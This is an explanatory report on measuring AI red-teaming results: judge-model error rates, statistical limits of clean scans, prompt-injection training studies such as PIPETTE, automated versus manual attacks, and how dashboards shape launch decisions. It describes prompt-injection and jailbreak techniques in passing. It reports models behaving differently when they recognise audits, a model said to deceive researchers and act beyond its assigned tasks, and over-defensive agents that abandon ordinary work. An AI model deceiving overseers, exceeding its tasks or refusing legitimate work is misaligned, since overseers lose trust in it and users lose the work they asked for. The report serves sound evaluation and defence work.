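Erez and colleagues tested how changing only a scanner's judge affects its results. They ran 25 of garak's attack categories against three models, including GPT-5-mini, and had garak's own judges and Grok 4.1 score the same replies. The verdicts differed on more than 5% of replies in 22 categories and on more than half in six. In the category on misleading claims, they differed on 97%. Since one of two conflicting verdicts must be wrong, at least one judge was wrong about roughly half of the replies in that category or more.

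Replacing garak's judges in the unstable categories raised accuracy from 72% to 89%. The researchers measured accuracy mostly by agreement with a third model, GPT-5.2, and the coin-flip study is a reason not to treat agreement between models as proof. But a check against human labels supported GPT-5.2's verdicts, so at least part of the improvement is probably real.

Scores can change a lot even if the judge is the same model. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 as a judge with twelve versions of its instructions, and the share of replies it called harmful moved by up to 24.2 percentage points. *MultiBreak* (2026) compared two recent safety judges, Qwen3Guard and gpt-oss-safeguard, and the attack success rates they reported differed by about 30% on two of the models tested. Neither result shows which verdicts were right, but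 a team that updates its judge between two scans could easily mistake the resulting change in score for a change in its product.

Newer methods can improve on a plain language-model judge but still make many mistakes. *Did the LLM Answer the Question?* (2026) tested one on human-labelled replies, 21% of which were real jailbreaks. Plain judges had F1 scores (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) between 0.07 and 0.58, depending on the model, and the new method scored between 0.61 and 0.69. If precision and recall were both 0.69, about three in ten flagged replies would be false alarms, and the judge would miss about three in ten real jailbreaks.

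#### A judge with published error rates

FAR.AI published unusually detailed error rates for the judge behind its security leaderboard. The judge, GPT-5.4-mini, scores each reply for compliance, relevance to the attacker's goal, and how many of the expected harmful details it contains (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026, *AI Security Leaderboard*). An attack counts as a success only if the reply reaches a set threshold on all three. Members of FAR.AI's red team labelled 600 replies, and the judge agreed with 89.0% of the final labels. It wrongly counted 2.3% of the failed attacks as successes and missed 23.6% of the real successes. The share missed ranged from 11% for cyber attacks to 33% for biology.

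A judge like this rarely mistakes a failed jailbreak for a successful one, so the main risk is that it makes a model look safer than it is. The leaderboard counts a jailbreak as universal if it works on at least 75% of the requests in a field. In biology, the judge detected only about 67% of real successes. If its misses were spread evenly, a jailbreak that worked on every biology request would score about 67% and wouldn't be counted as universal.

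Timm and colleagues acknowledge that there may be more universal jailbreaks than they found. They argue that the comparison between models still holds because the judge's error rates were similar across models. This is convincing for Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.3, where the judge missed 25% and 23% of the real successes. But the labelled samples for Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, the models that looked safest, contained no real successes, so the judge's miss rate for them is unknown.

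#### Where judging is easier or harder

Judges do better when a successful attack leaves a visible effect. In *Defense-as-Skill* (2026), a study of attacks on AI agents, people checked records of the agents' actions against specific criteria. An agent that only read a malicious instruction didn't count as compromised. The human verdicts matched one judge's in 94% of sampled cases and another's in 98%, and every error was a failed attack that the judge had called successful. Half of each sample were attacks the judge had called successful, so about 12% and 4% of those calls were wrong.

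*LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found that language models recognise explicit harms such as violence better than unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance. A bank that tests its chatbot mostly cares about unsafe advice.

The bank could write its own policy into the judge's instructions, but the judge may not follow it. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 judges, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, with altered definitions of safety. One definition counted every mention of self-harm as safe and every mention of sexual content as unsafe. On a multilingual set of prompts, the judges changed only about 5% of their verdicts when they should have changed more than 15%.

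When Alloula and colleagues asked the judges to sort the same prompts into classes "1" and "2" under the same rules, without mentioning safety, the judges adapted more than twice as well, so they weren't simply failing to understand the rules. The researchers conclude that a company trying to apply its own policy may end up applying that of the lab that trained the judge. Most of the tests used users' requests instead of models' replies, though the researchers report a similar pattern for replies.

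### Checking a judge by hand

Human labels are the best available check, but they take time to collect and contain errors too. Song says that Microsoft's team spent months building a set of several hundred graded examples for PyRIT. The scanner can now print a judge's measured accuracy beside scan results if someone has already evaluated that setup. A change to the model, its instructions or its sampling settings can count as a new setup, which is sensible because a change of wording can move the score a lot.

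Accuracy alone is a poor measure of a judge's reliability. Microsoft's documentation warns that it can mislead when one outcome is much more common than the other. If 2% of attacks succeed, a judge that never flags an attack as successful is 98% accurate but misses every success. Users need to know what share of successful attacks the judge catches and what share of failed attacks it wrongly flags as successful.

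People should label replies without seeing the judge's verdict. The labelling form in *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* showed the verdict, which the paper concedes pulls people towards agreeing with the judge. Timm and colleagues avoided this problem when they re-examined the 84 replies on which the judge and the first human label disagreed. The reviewers saw neither verdict and overturned 18 of the human labels. But the team didn't recheck the 516 replies on which the judge and the human agreed, so the review could raise the measured agreement but not lower it, and any mistakes the two shared remain.

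Human labellers also need a clear definition of a harmful reply. For *A Coin Flip for Safety*, labellers counted a reply as harmful if the model tried to comply, even if its malicious code wouldn't run. FAR.AI's labellers counted a reply only if it gave specific, usable guidance. A judge that does well by one of these standards could do badly by the other.

A team can avoid the unstable correction formula by labelling replies from its own scan. It takes one random sample of the replies that the judge flagged and another of those it passed, and then calculates:

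true rate = ASR × (share of flagged replies that are real successes) + (1 − ASR) × (share of passed replies that are real successes)

In the 1,000 attacks on system A, the judge flagged 172 replies and passed 828. About 9% of the flagged replies and 0.6% of the passed ones were real successes. Adding the real successes from both groups gives the true rate of 2%. This method doesn't divide by a small number or assume that the judge makes the same errors on another model.

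Checking the passed replies is harder, because a random 100 of the 828 would probably contain at most one real success. If the sample contained none, the team could conclude only that the success rate among passed replies was below about 3%, using the rule of thumb for trials without a failure. That could still mean as many as 25 successes. Lowering that limit to 1% would take about 300 labels. A team with less time could start with the categories where its judge is known to miss the most.

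## What does a low attack success rate leave untested?

Suppose a scanner makes 300 attacks on a chatbot, and people who read all 300 replies confirm that none succeeded. The chatbot may still fail sometimes. If its true failure rate is 1%, the chance of 300 clean results is 0.99^300, or about 5%. So the scan rules out failure rates above 1% with 95% confidence, but it can't rule out lower ones.

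More generally, if p is the true failure rate, n independent tests all come out clean with probability (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives the highest failure rate that still fits the result:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The table applies this to a chatbot with 100,000 uses a day.

| Clean tests | Highest failure rate (95% confidence) | Failures a day at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 3,000 |
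| 300 | 1% | 1,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 100 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 1 |

These are upper limits, and the true number of failures may be zero. But a company that wanted evidence of no more than one failure a day would need to run 300,000 tests without a failure.

Medical researchers use the same rule when a drug trial records no side effects. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for people who combine trial results, advises asking how thoroughly the researchers looked for harm, how many patients they studied and for how long. In an AI scan, thoroughness depends partly on the judge. If the judge catches only half of the successful attacks, the upper limit doubles from 3/n to 6/n.

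### When the limit is too low

The 3/n rule assumes that the tests are independent and randomly sampled from the conditions in which the system is used. AI scans rarely meet either assumption.

Many tests repeat one another. If the 300 attacks consist of 30 rewordings of each of ten ideas, and the chatbot responds the same way to every rewording of an idea, the team has in effect run ten tests. Ten tests with no failures are consistent with a failure rate of up to 26%. Chatbots usually respond similarly but not identically to rewordings, so the right upper limit would be between 1% and 26%.

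Real use may also include situations that the tests leave out. Suppose customers upload a document in a tenth of a bank chatbot's conversations, but none of the scan's tests include one. The 1% limit then applies only to the other nine tenths, and the scan gives no limit for conversations with documents. The overall failure rate could be as high as 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 100%, or 10.9%.

The average attack success rate across a set of tests doesn't usefully predict how often an adaptive attacker will succeed, because such an attacker changes method in response to the defence and concentrates on whatever works. *AutoPI* (2026) cites a study of twelve defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, most of which originally had reported attack success rates near zero. Once the attackers adapted, the rates exceeded 90% for most of the twelve. In another study the paper cites, attackers with inside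 knowledge of the system achieved success rates above 50% against all eight agent defences tested.

### Thousands of attacks, a few techniques

Developers often collect the attacks that worked on a model and retrain the model to resist them. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether tools with a higher attack success rate provide better training material. It focused on indirect prompt injection, which targets AI agents through the material they read.

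Two published attack tools, PISmith and RL-Hammer, targeted a small open model, Qwen3-4B, on 560 practice tasks. PISmith hijacked the model at least once on 69% of the tasks and found 7,132 working attacks. RL-Hammer succeeded on 33% of the tasks and found 4,282.

The researchers then retrained one copy of the model on each collection. They tested both copies on 40 tasks from a different benchmark, using three kinds of attack that neither copy had trained on, and recorded the result of whichever kind worked best. Attacks succeeded in 19 of the 40 tasks against the copy trained on PISmith's larger collection, and in 11 against the copy trained on RL-Hammer's smaller collection.

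They repeated the comparison with a second model, Llama 3.1 8B, and with a second training method. In reinforcement learning, the model tries the tasks itself and gets a reward for finishing them without being hijacked. In supervised fine-tuning, it learns to copy recordings of correct behaviour. They also built their own tool, PIPETTE, and its collections appear in the last column.

| Model and training method | Tasks hijacked (of 40), RL-Hammer's attacks | Tasks hijacked, PISmith's attacks | Tasks hijacked, PIPETTE's attacks |
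|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 11 | 19 | 8 |
| Qwen3-4B, supervised fine-tuning | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, reinforcement learning | 10 | 11 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, supervised fine-tuning | 6 | 8 | 2 |

PISmith found more attacks than RL-Hammer on both models, but its collection of attacks produced the weaker defence in three of the four settings and the stronger one in the fourth. Two of those three gaps are only one or two tasks. Even a gap as large as 19 tasks against 11 would arise by chance about one time in ten if the two results were independent. Both copies faced the same tasks, so a task-by-task comparison could give a firmer answer.

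The 40 tasks were also unusually hard to defend. He and colleagues chose them because simpler attacks had already succeeded on them against the unprotected Qwen3-4B, so 19 out of 40 isn't an estimate of how often the agent would fail in general. The results are good evidence that a bigger collection of attacks doesn't guarantee a better defence, but only weak evidence that it makes the defence worse.

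He and colleagues think PISmith mostly used the same few techniques on more tasks. During training, an attack tool earns a reward for each successful attack. Once it finds a technique that works, such as telling the agent that the user's task is already finished, it can keep earning rewards by reusing it everywhere. PISmith and RL-Hammer both have features meant to keep the attacks varied, but these respond to differences in the text. RL-Hammer's developers found that it could satisfy them by changing capitalization or adding irrelevant words. A model retrained on thousands of such variants may learn to resist one technique but remain vulnerable to others.

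To test this explanation, the researchers used a language model to sort each tool's successful attacks into techniques. Another model graded, from 0 to 1, how fully those techniques accounted for a set of attacks the tool had never seen. On Qwen3-4B, RL-Hammer's score levelled off at about 0.2, and PISmith's stopped rising early in the run. PIPETTE, which gets an extra reward when a working attack uses a new technique, reached about 0.6. It also found the most attacks on that model, 8,299, and its collections gave the best defence in all four settings. A large collection can therefore be very useful if it's varied, but its size doesn't measure its variety.

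This part of the evidence is less certain because nobody had checked the grading model against human judgement, and the tools differed in other ways, including how they sampled attacks. He and colleagues don't claim that a lack of variety fully explains the results.

Zorz (2026) points out in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* that a vendor may say it tested an agent against thousands of successful attacks when many of them were the same attack. The study was about training data, but the same doubt applies to a clean scan. Ten thousand failed attacks could represent 20 techniques or 500, and the attack success rate would be the same either way. *AutoPI* treats the number of distinct techniques that work as a separate goal for red teaming, and a scanner could similarly report how many distinct techniques it tried.

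### Equal scores, unequal defences

He and colleagues also compared two earlier defences, Meta-SecAlign and SecOPD, with their own complete defence, which combines PIPETTE's attacks with a new training method. Fixed attacks use text written in advance. Adaptive attackers could revise an attack after each failure, for up to about 250 tries per task. The researchers ran two kinds of adaptive attack, and the table gives the higher success rate of the two.

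| Model and defence | Fixed attacks, average over 420 tasks | Adaptive attacks, 40 hard tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, Meta-SecAlign | 0.8% | 12.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, PIPETTE | 0.4% | 2.5% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, SecOPD | 0.5% | 30% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, PIPETTE | 0.5% | 5% |

The rates in the last column would be higher even if the attackers hadn't adapted, because the tasks were harder and repeated tries alone raise the success rate. But the two defences on Qwen3.6-27B faced the same tasks with the same limit on tries. A buyer who saw only the fixed-attack scores would have had no reason to prefer either defence, yet adaptive attacks hijacked the agent in 12 of 40 tasks with SecOPD and 2 of 40 with PIPETTE.

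PIPETTE's low attack success rates also come from limited tests. The adaptive attackers used a small model to write their attacks, and He and colleagues acknowledge that attackers with a larger budget might succeed more often.

An agent with a low attack success rate may also have become less useful. An agent that stops work whenever a document looks suspicious is hard to hijack, but it leaves the user's task unfinished. After supervised fine-tuning on RL-Hammer's attacks, Llama 3.1 8B completed only 15% of ordinary tasks with no attack present, down from 40%. With PIPETTE's full defence, Llama 3.1 8B completed 41%.

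### Flaws outside the prompt list

*Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes what Microsoft's AI red team learned from the more than 100 products it had tested by October 2024. Many of the paper's examples are failures that a standard set of text prompts would miss.

Some flaws are in the software around the model. One video-processing product relied on an outdated component, and an attacker could have used a specially made video file to reach the company's internal systems. A scan of the model alone would have missed this flaw. In another operation, testers combined several weaknesses in one system to extract private user data. Testing the model alone can also overstate risk, because the finished product's filters may block an attack that works on the model.

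A low attack success rate on text prompts also leaves other types of input untested. One model usually refused harmful requests typed as text, so it would have scored well on a text-only scan, but it often complied when the same kind of request appeared in an image.

Many failures involve no attacker. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested an image generator for stereotypes by asking for scenes such as a secretary talking to a boss, without specifying anyone's gender. They generated 50 images for each prompt and labelled the people by hand. They argue that harmful content is probably worse when an ordinary user gets it by accident than when someone has worked to produce it. An attack success rate doesn't cover these accidents unless the scan also includes ordinary requests.

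Long conversations are difficult to test because each reply depends on what came before. A reply may be acceptable on its own but harmful to someone who has been growing more desperate for an hour. The team played distressed users in long conversations with chatbots, for example someone who had lost a loved one or was thinking about self-harm. They were still working with experts in psychology, sociology and medicine on guidelines for telling acceptable behaviour from risky behaviour, so a scanner's developers would have had no settled standard to program into a judge.

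Conversation length also matters for simpler failures, because a conversation with 100 replies gives the model 100 chances to fail. A team that measures failures per reply therefore needs to convert that rate to failures per conversation before comparing it with complaints per conversation.

A scanner can't test for a harm until someone has defined it. When models became more persuasive, Microsoft's team investigated whether one could run a phone scam. They connected a model to speech-to-text and text-to-speech software and showed that it could hold a natural spoken conversation aimed at deceiving someone. Developers can turn a discovery like this into an automated test.

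Systems also change after a scan. A bank may give its chatbot access to a new database, or the company that supplies the underlying model may replace it. Even if the chatbot stays the same, attackers can find new techniques. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes three approaches: fixed tests, monitoring during training and deployment, and a form of stress testing it calls adversarial auditing. Monitoring can detect changes that an earlier test couldn't have covered.

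Some models also recognise tests. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that in 43% of Anthropic's automated audit transcripts, Claude Mythos 5.2 appeared to treat the situation as a test and let that influence a real choice. It adds that Anthropic gave little indication of how the model's behaviour changed as a result.

### Automated against manual attacks

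These gaps don't justify going back to testing everything by hand. Microsoft's team found that fully manual testing had become impractical as products grew in number and capability. It built PyRIT to try many more prompts and attack strategies than people could, and to repeat them often enough to estimate how likely a failure was.

*The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study that favours automation. It covers 214,271 attempts by 1,674 people on 30 challenges over 400 days. The challenges ran on Crucible, a public website where people try to make protected language models do things such as reveal a secret. The researchers counted each person's work on one challenge as a case. People solved the challenge in 69.5% of cases involving automation and 47.6% of entirely manual cases.

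The comparison is unfair because automated sessions averaged 472.5 attempts and manual sessions averaged eight, which gave the automated ones about 59 times as many chances to succeed. Mulla and colleagues don't report how the two would compare given the same number of attempts or the same amount of time.

The way the researchers identified automation makes this worse. They didn't ask participants whether they had used a script. They first labelled sessions with more than 1,000 requests as automated and those with ten or fewer as manual, then trained a classifier on these and other labels. The number of requests was the classifier's most important feature. Language models made the final decisions on sessions that seemed likely to be automated. A person who gave up after three attempts would therefore count as a manual failure, while someone who kept going was more likely to end up in the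 automated group. The method could also bias the comparison against automation, because a script that succeeded on its fifth try would probably count as manual.

The participants chose their own methods, and people who can write an attack script may be more skilled or more determined than those who can't. Only 347 of roughly 6,600 cases involved automation. All the researchers were from Dreadnode, which runs Crucible and sells automated red teaming.

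Two other objections are weaker. More than half of the "automated" cases also included manual sessions, so human work may have produced some of the successes. But the success rate was 63.1% in these mixed cases and 76.9% in the purely automated ones, so leaving out the mixed cases would raise automation's success rate. Easier challenges don't seem to explain the gap either. Mulla and colleagues argue that people mostly automate the harder ones, and in their results automation had a higher success rate on 25 of the 30 challenges, though some of those comparisons rest on only one or two automated solutions.

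Successful manual attacks took a median of 1.5 minutes, against 11.6 minutes for automated ones. This difference is hard to interpret because people have little reason to write a script for a puzzle they can quickly solve by hand, so the automated attacks may have been used on harder puzzles.

The study shows that persistence works and suggests that automation makes it easier. In one session, a script succeeded on its 614th attempt, long after most people would have stopped. Real attackers can use scripts too, so a defence tested only by hand may be weaker than it seems. But the scripts in this study came from people who were working on one particular challenge and could adapt as they learned. Running a standard scan is quite different, so the 69.5% figure is weak evidence of how well such a scan would do.

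A fairer experiment would randomly assign testers to work by hand, with a script, or both, and give every group the same time and budget. It should also count the distinct flaws each group finds, because a script might find one flaw 500 times while a person finds three different flaws.

Several sources recommend combining automated and manual red teaming. Srivastava and colleagues note that manual red teaming requires skilled people, planning and time, and favour automation with human oversight. *Effective Automation to Support the Human Infrastructure in AI Red Teaming* (2025) argues that automation should complement human judgement because red teaming still has no standard measure of success. It also compares red teaming to content moderation, where people spend their days looking at disturbing material. Automation could spare red teamers some of that exposure, which Bullwinkel and colleagues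 also describe as a burden on their team.

### Rerunning known attacks

Automation's advantage is clearest in regression testing, which means rerunning attacks that once worked. If a bank fixes a flaw that let users extract account details, it can repeat the original attack after every update to check that the flaw hasn't returned. This tests for one known flaw, so the bank doesn't need to know what share of all possible flaws its scanner can find.

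The bank does need to repeat the attack enough times. Suppose an attack used to succeed 20% of the time and the fix did nothing. Five tries would still all fail about a third of the time (0.8^5). Rearranging the 3/n rule shows that the bank needs about 3/p tries for a 95% chance of catching an attack that succeeds with probability p. This means 15 tries for this attack and 300 for one that succeeds 1% of the time.

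The bank should rerun its whole collection of attacks, including those unrelated to the latest change, because fixing one problem can create another. Bullwinkel and colleagues recommend repeated rounds of attack and repair for this reason, and Microsoft used such rounds on its Phi-3 models. They don't expect the process to make a system perfectly secure, and they cite theoretical work showing that if a model has any chance of producing an output, some long enough prompt will elicit it. The practical aim is to make an attack cost more than it's worth to the attacker.

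Rerunning the same attacks becomes less informative if developers also train the model on them, because the model may then pass every regression test while remaining vulnerable to the underlying technique. A team can guard against this by reserving some attacks for testing, including some that use techniques absent from the training set.

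## How do red-teaming dashboards shape decisions about risk?

An engineer can rerun an old attack and read the replies to see what happened, but a manager who has to approve a launch usually gets a dashboard or a PDF instead. Its numbers depend on choices about counting that the manager may never notice.

### What managers see

Dreadnode's *Overview Dashboard* describes a page with one risk level for the whole project at the top: critical, high, medium or low. The page also shows the attack success rate (ASR) and the number of findings at each severity. A bar shows successful attacks in red, partial successes in yellow, resisted attacks in green and errors in grey. Dreadnode also maps the findings to outside frameworks, such as NIST's AI Risk Management Framework and a list of the ten main risks for language-model applications from OWASP, a software security organisation.

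Palo Alto Networks, a large security company, gives each scanned system a risk score from 0 to 100. Specialists can download every attempted attack as a spreadsheet, while executives get a PDF, according to the company's *AI Red Teaming using Attack Library Report*. Its *AI Red Teaming Executive Reports* says the PDF is for people who need high-level insights instead of technical detail. The PDF opens with a generated summary of the main risks, which, according to the company's *AI Summary for AI Red Teaming Scans*, "eliminates the need for manual interpretation of technical data".

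Bank executives need summaries because they won't read 5,000 chatbot replies. But someone who examines the data by hand may notice that a fifth of the attacks ended in an error, or that one category was full of harmless questions.

### One scan, several success rates

Suppose a company runs 1,000 attacks on its chatbot. Of these, 200 end in an error, such as a timeout, and 40 of the other 800 succeed. Someone then suppresses 25 of the 40 successes.

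| Way of counting | Calculation | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Successes among all attacks | 40 / 1,000 | 4.0% |
| Successes among attacks with a valid reply | 40 / 800 | 5.0% |
| After suppression, with all valid replies in the denominator | 15 / 800 | 1.9% |
| After suppression, with the 25 suppressed attacks removed from the denominator too | 15 / 775 | 1.9% |
| After suppression, with errors in the denominator | 15 / 1,000 | 1.5% |

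The chatbot is the same in every row. The rate falls by more than half because suppression removes 25 successes from the numerator. Any change to the denominator makes almost no difference here.

Vendors count differently. Mend, another security company, describes its own version in *Red Teaming Dashboards*.

| Product | Attacks that end in an error | Findings that a user corrects or suppresses |
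|---|---|---|
| Dreadnode | The published formula divides by all attack runs and makes no exception for errors | A finding reclassified as a refusal stops counting as a success, and the formula still divides by all runs |
| Palo Alto Networks | The ASR excludes them | The user can have the ASR recalculated after correcting a verdict |
| Mend | The dashboard counts them separately from passes and failures | Suppressed findings disappear from statistics and summary reports, and suppression changes the ASR in the compliance section; Mend doesn't specify the denominator |

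Vendors also define a successful attack differently. Dreadnode counts every finding of low severity or above, which is how its Llama Scout demonstration reached an attack success rate (ASR) of 85%. Palo Alto Networks runs each attack several times and counts it as one success if any attempt works, so its ASR can be much higher than the success rate per reply.

Excluding errors is reasonable if they occur at random. But if the longest and most elaborate attacks tend to time out, the remaining 800 aren't a representative sample. Without rerunning the 200, the company knows only that between 40 and 240 of the 1,000 attacks would have succeeded, or 4% to 24%.

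Missing results can make a bad system look good. *Assessing Risks of Large Language Models in Mental Health Support* (2026) tested AI therapists on simulated patients with alcohol problems. The researchers included one deliberately harmful therapist to check that their method could detect it. This therapist caused more dropouts and more adverse outcomes overall than the ordinary AI therapists but fewer recorded self-harm crises, so a manager who looked only at those crises would have preferred it. It probably had fewer recorded crises because patients quit before reaching one.

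### What readers take from a score

No published study appears to have measured how a red-teaming dashboard changes real decisions. The mental health project came fairly close by testing its dashboard on clinicians, engineers, red teamers and policy experts. For each task, participants had five minutes to study the results and two minutes to answer. A clinician might judge whether an AI therapist was safe enough for a patient referral, and an engineer might choose a model to build on. But everyone used the dashboard, so the experiment couldn't show whether they would have decided differently without it.

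The same gap exists for other tools meant to make AI development more responsible, such as fairness checkers and documentation templates. *A Scoping Study of Evaluation Practices for Responsible AI Tools* (Berman, Goyal and Madaio, 2024) reviewed 37 publications that evaluated 27 of these tools. Most tested whether people found the tool easy to use, usually in a small laboratory study, and few tested whether it changed how anyone developed AI. A dashboard could do very well in usability studies and still have no effect on risk.

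In *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence*, Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) built a public dashboard that grades models on four kinds of serious risk, such as help with cyber attacks. They let 21 people explore it freely and then asked how well they understood it. Twenty said they understood what the score represents, but only ten said they understood what it does not represent. Twelve responded favourably when asked whether the dashboard made missing evidence clear.

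The participants were a convenience sample and rated their own understanding instead of taking a test, so some of the twenty may have been wrong about the score. This dashboard was also designed to show its limits, with links to each test's source and controls for changing the assumptions. If half its readers were still unsure what the score left out, readers of a one-page executive summary may well do worse, though nobody has compared the two.

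### Release

Dashboards make it easy to set a simple rule for launching, such as an ASR below 5%. With 40 successes in 800 valid attacks, the company in the example has an ASR of exactly 5% and just fails. It could repair the chatbot, but it could also lower the rate to 4% by either including the errors in the denominator or adding 200 attacks that the chatbot already resists.

A team might get a passing result just by running the scan again. If the limit is 5% and the true rate is exactly 5%, each fresh scan of 800 independent attacks has roughly an even chance of coming out below the limit, and the chance that at least one of three scans passes is almost nine in ten. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to become unreliable once people treat it as a target. It can happen without anyone cheating, because people look harder for mistakes in a result that blocks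 the launch than in one that allows it.

The cutoffs between severity levels cause a similar problem. In Dreadnode's system, a judge scores each attack from 0 to 1. An attack that scores 0.3 is a low-severity finding and counts towards the ASR, but one that scores 0.29 doesn't count. The cutoff between medium and high severity is 0.7. Judges aren't nearly accurate enough for differences of 0.01 to mean anything, so a small shift in a judge's scores can change the ASR, and perhaps the overall risk level, when the product hasn't changed. Mend lets users choose the lowest severity that counts against compliance. If they choose "medium", every low-severity failure counts as a pass.

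Some testers do face pressure to pass a product. In *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 17 people in China who did red teaming or closely related work. Testing usually began after developers had built the product, and four interviewees said it happened just before release, when a serious finding would be expensive to fix. One interviewee said his boss had hinted that the testers should let the defending team win to avoid trouble later.

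Another interviewee's team found that it could pause the sensors feeding an AI weather system. Furious managers ordered the team to stop, although the defenders had no way to fix the flaw. An engineer at an online retailer said the company aimed to be the "second least" compliant on AI safety, because regulators would go after whoever came last.

These accounts come from a small group recruited through professional networks, more than half of whom had less than a year of red-teaming experience, so they can't show how common such pressure is. But they are evidence that a low number of findings can reflect a manager's instructions as much as the system's safety.

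Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, examined six publicly reported red-teaming exercises on systems that included GPT-4, Bing Chat and two versions of Claude. Every exercise found problems, but none led a developer to withhold its model. The developers often gave few details of their fixes, so outsiders couldn't tell whether they had dealt with the problems. Feffer and colleagues warn that red teaming could become an "approval-stamping process", in which a company cites its testing as reassurance without saying what it found or fixed.

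They argue that presenting red teaming as the answer to every possible risk "verges on security theater", meaning a visible precaution that reassures people without making them much safer. They object to this use of red teaming, but not to the practice itself. In all six cases, red teaming revealed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed.

The release of all six models is weaker evidence than it looks, because releasing a model after repairing it can be the right decision. The researchers also found their cases by searching public reports and news stories, and a company that quietly cancels a model has little reason to publish an account of its red teaming. Still, they identify a structural reason for concern, which is that conflicting interests may keep an internal team from ever recommending that a release be blocked, while an outside team usually lacks the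 power to block one.

A counterexample came in September 2026, when OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Ray (2026) reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model* that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety. Citing The Wall Street Journal, Gangwar (2026) wrote in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra* that the model had failed to follow instructions in internal tests, tried to deceive researchers and acted beyond its assigned tasks.

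OpenAI's cancelled launch shows that safety tests can stop a release even at a company that had been releasing models very quickly. OpenAI's methods include monitoring and adversarial audits, so the decision didn't rest on an automated scan alone. The company had released GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and two more models the week before, so cancelling this one didn't leave it without a new product. A start-up with a single chatbot would find the same decision much harder.

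Bad results may influence launches more than good ones. For *More than Marketing?*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2024) interviewed 19 people in research, product development and policy about AI benchmarks (standard tests for comparing models). A poor score was more likely to rule a model out than a good score was to get it approved. One interviewee called a very poor result a "hammer blow" that could end a project. Another, who builds safety tests, got "very nervous" when colleagues said a benchmark showed a model was ready to launch.

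This asymmetry makes sense because one confirmed leak of customer data proves that a chatbot can leak, while a hundred failed attempts don't prove that it can't. Dreadnode's advice partly follows the same logic, saying that a model isn't ready for production if the important frameworks show low coverage or high attack success rates. But high coverage and low success rates don't prove that a model is ready. Hardy and colleagues studied benchmarks, and managers may treat red-teaming dashboards differently, especially when a vendor offers them as a basis for "go/no-go decisions".

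*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) says an executive making such a decision should have a list of possible actions, the consequences of each and some idea of how likely those consequences are. An ASR supplies only part of the last item. It estimates how often certain attacks work, but not how many people will try them, how much damage they would do or what consequences delaying the launch would have. The paper also warns that charts can influence decision-makers through their feelings and biases. A large green bar, for instance, may reassure someone more than the tests behind it justify.

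### Purchase

A buyer comparing two models has to decide whether typical or worst-case behaviour matters more. Emmerson and colleagues' dashboard lets users switch between a score for each. The researchers took 1,188 test items from 19 public benchmarks and tested each in several versions, including rewordings and a realistic workplace scenario. The average score uses all the altered versions, while the worst-case score uses only the altered version of each item on which the model did worst. Both leave out the original wording, which models may have seen in training. Higher scores mean safer behaviour.

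| Model | Average score | Worst-case score |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 72.4 | 35.8 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 72.4 | 50.3 |
| Qwen 3.7 Flash | 72.3 | 49.3 |

The average score gives a buyer no reason to prefer any of the three models. Llama's worst-case score is far below the others, which suggests that rephrasing a request is more likely to get past its defences. Switching from the average to the worst case lowered scores by 14 to 37 points across all 18 models. Some drop is expected because the lowest of several results can't be above their average, so the differences between models are more informative than the drop itself. The worst-case score is more useful to a company that expects determined attackers.

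The dashboard also has a slider for the model's capability, since a more capable model may do more damage when it misbehaves. If s is the safety score, c is capability on a scale from 0 to 100, and w is the weight that the user chooses, then:

score = s^(1 − w) × (100 − c)^w

If model A has a safety score of 85 and a capability of 60, and model B has a safety score of 70 and a capability of 30, their ranking depends on the weight w. With w = 0, A wins by 85 to 70. With w = 0.5, A's score falls to about 58 while B's stays at 70, so B wins. Neither weight is correct for everyone. Someone choosing a model for a customer helpdesk may care mostly about how it behaves, while a regulator may care more about what it could do if misused. Most dashboards fix such choices in advance and show the buyer only the ranking.

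Adding up different harms can hide the most serious ones. Among the simulated AI therapists, plain ChatGPT had the fewest adverse outcomes, with 217 against 262 for a version of Gemini instructed to use a counselling method. But ChatGPT's patients had seven severe psychological breakdowns and three suicides, while Gemini's had two breakdowns and one suicide. These counts are too small to show that Gemini was safer, but they are a good reason for a clinic not to choose by the total alone.

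Buyers also choose between tests. *How To Build AI Red Teams That Actually Work*, from the research firm Forrester, puts the price at $25,000 for basic automated testing and up to $200,000 for an assessment of the whole system. Both may produce a page with an attack success rate and a coloured rating, though the more expensive test may cover infrastructure and software connections that the cheaper one leaves out. Forrester also advises security teams to link red teaming to revenue, partly because customers want safety reports. That could win more money for testing, but it also gives the seller a reason to produce a report that looks good. A buyer should therefore ask for the list of what the seller tested and the rule for counting successes, as well as the score.

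### Where to spend effort

A security team that can fix only a few things this month will probably start with whatever its dashboard shows in red. The colour often comes from a risk matrix, which sorts each risk into one band for likelihood and another for severity, then assigns a colour to each combination. This sorting can put very different risks in the same band and separate nearly identical ones.

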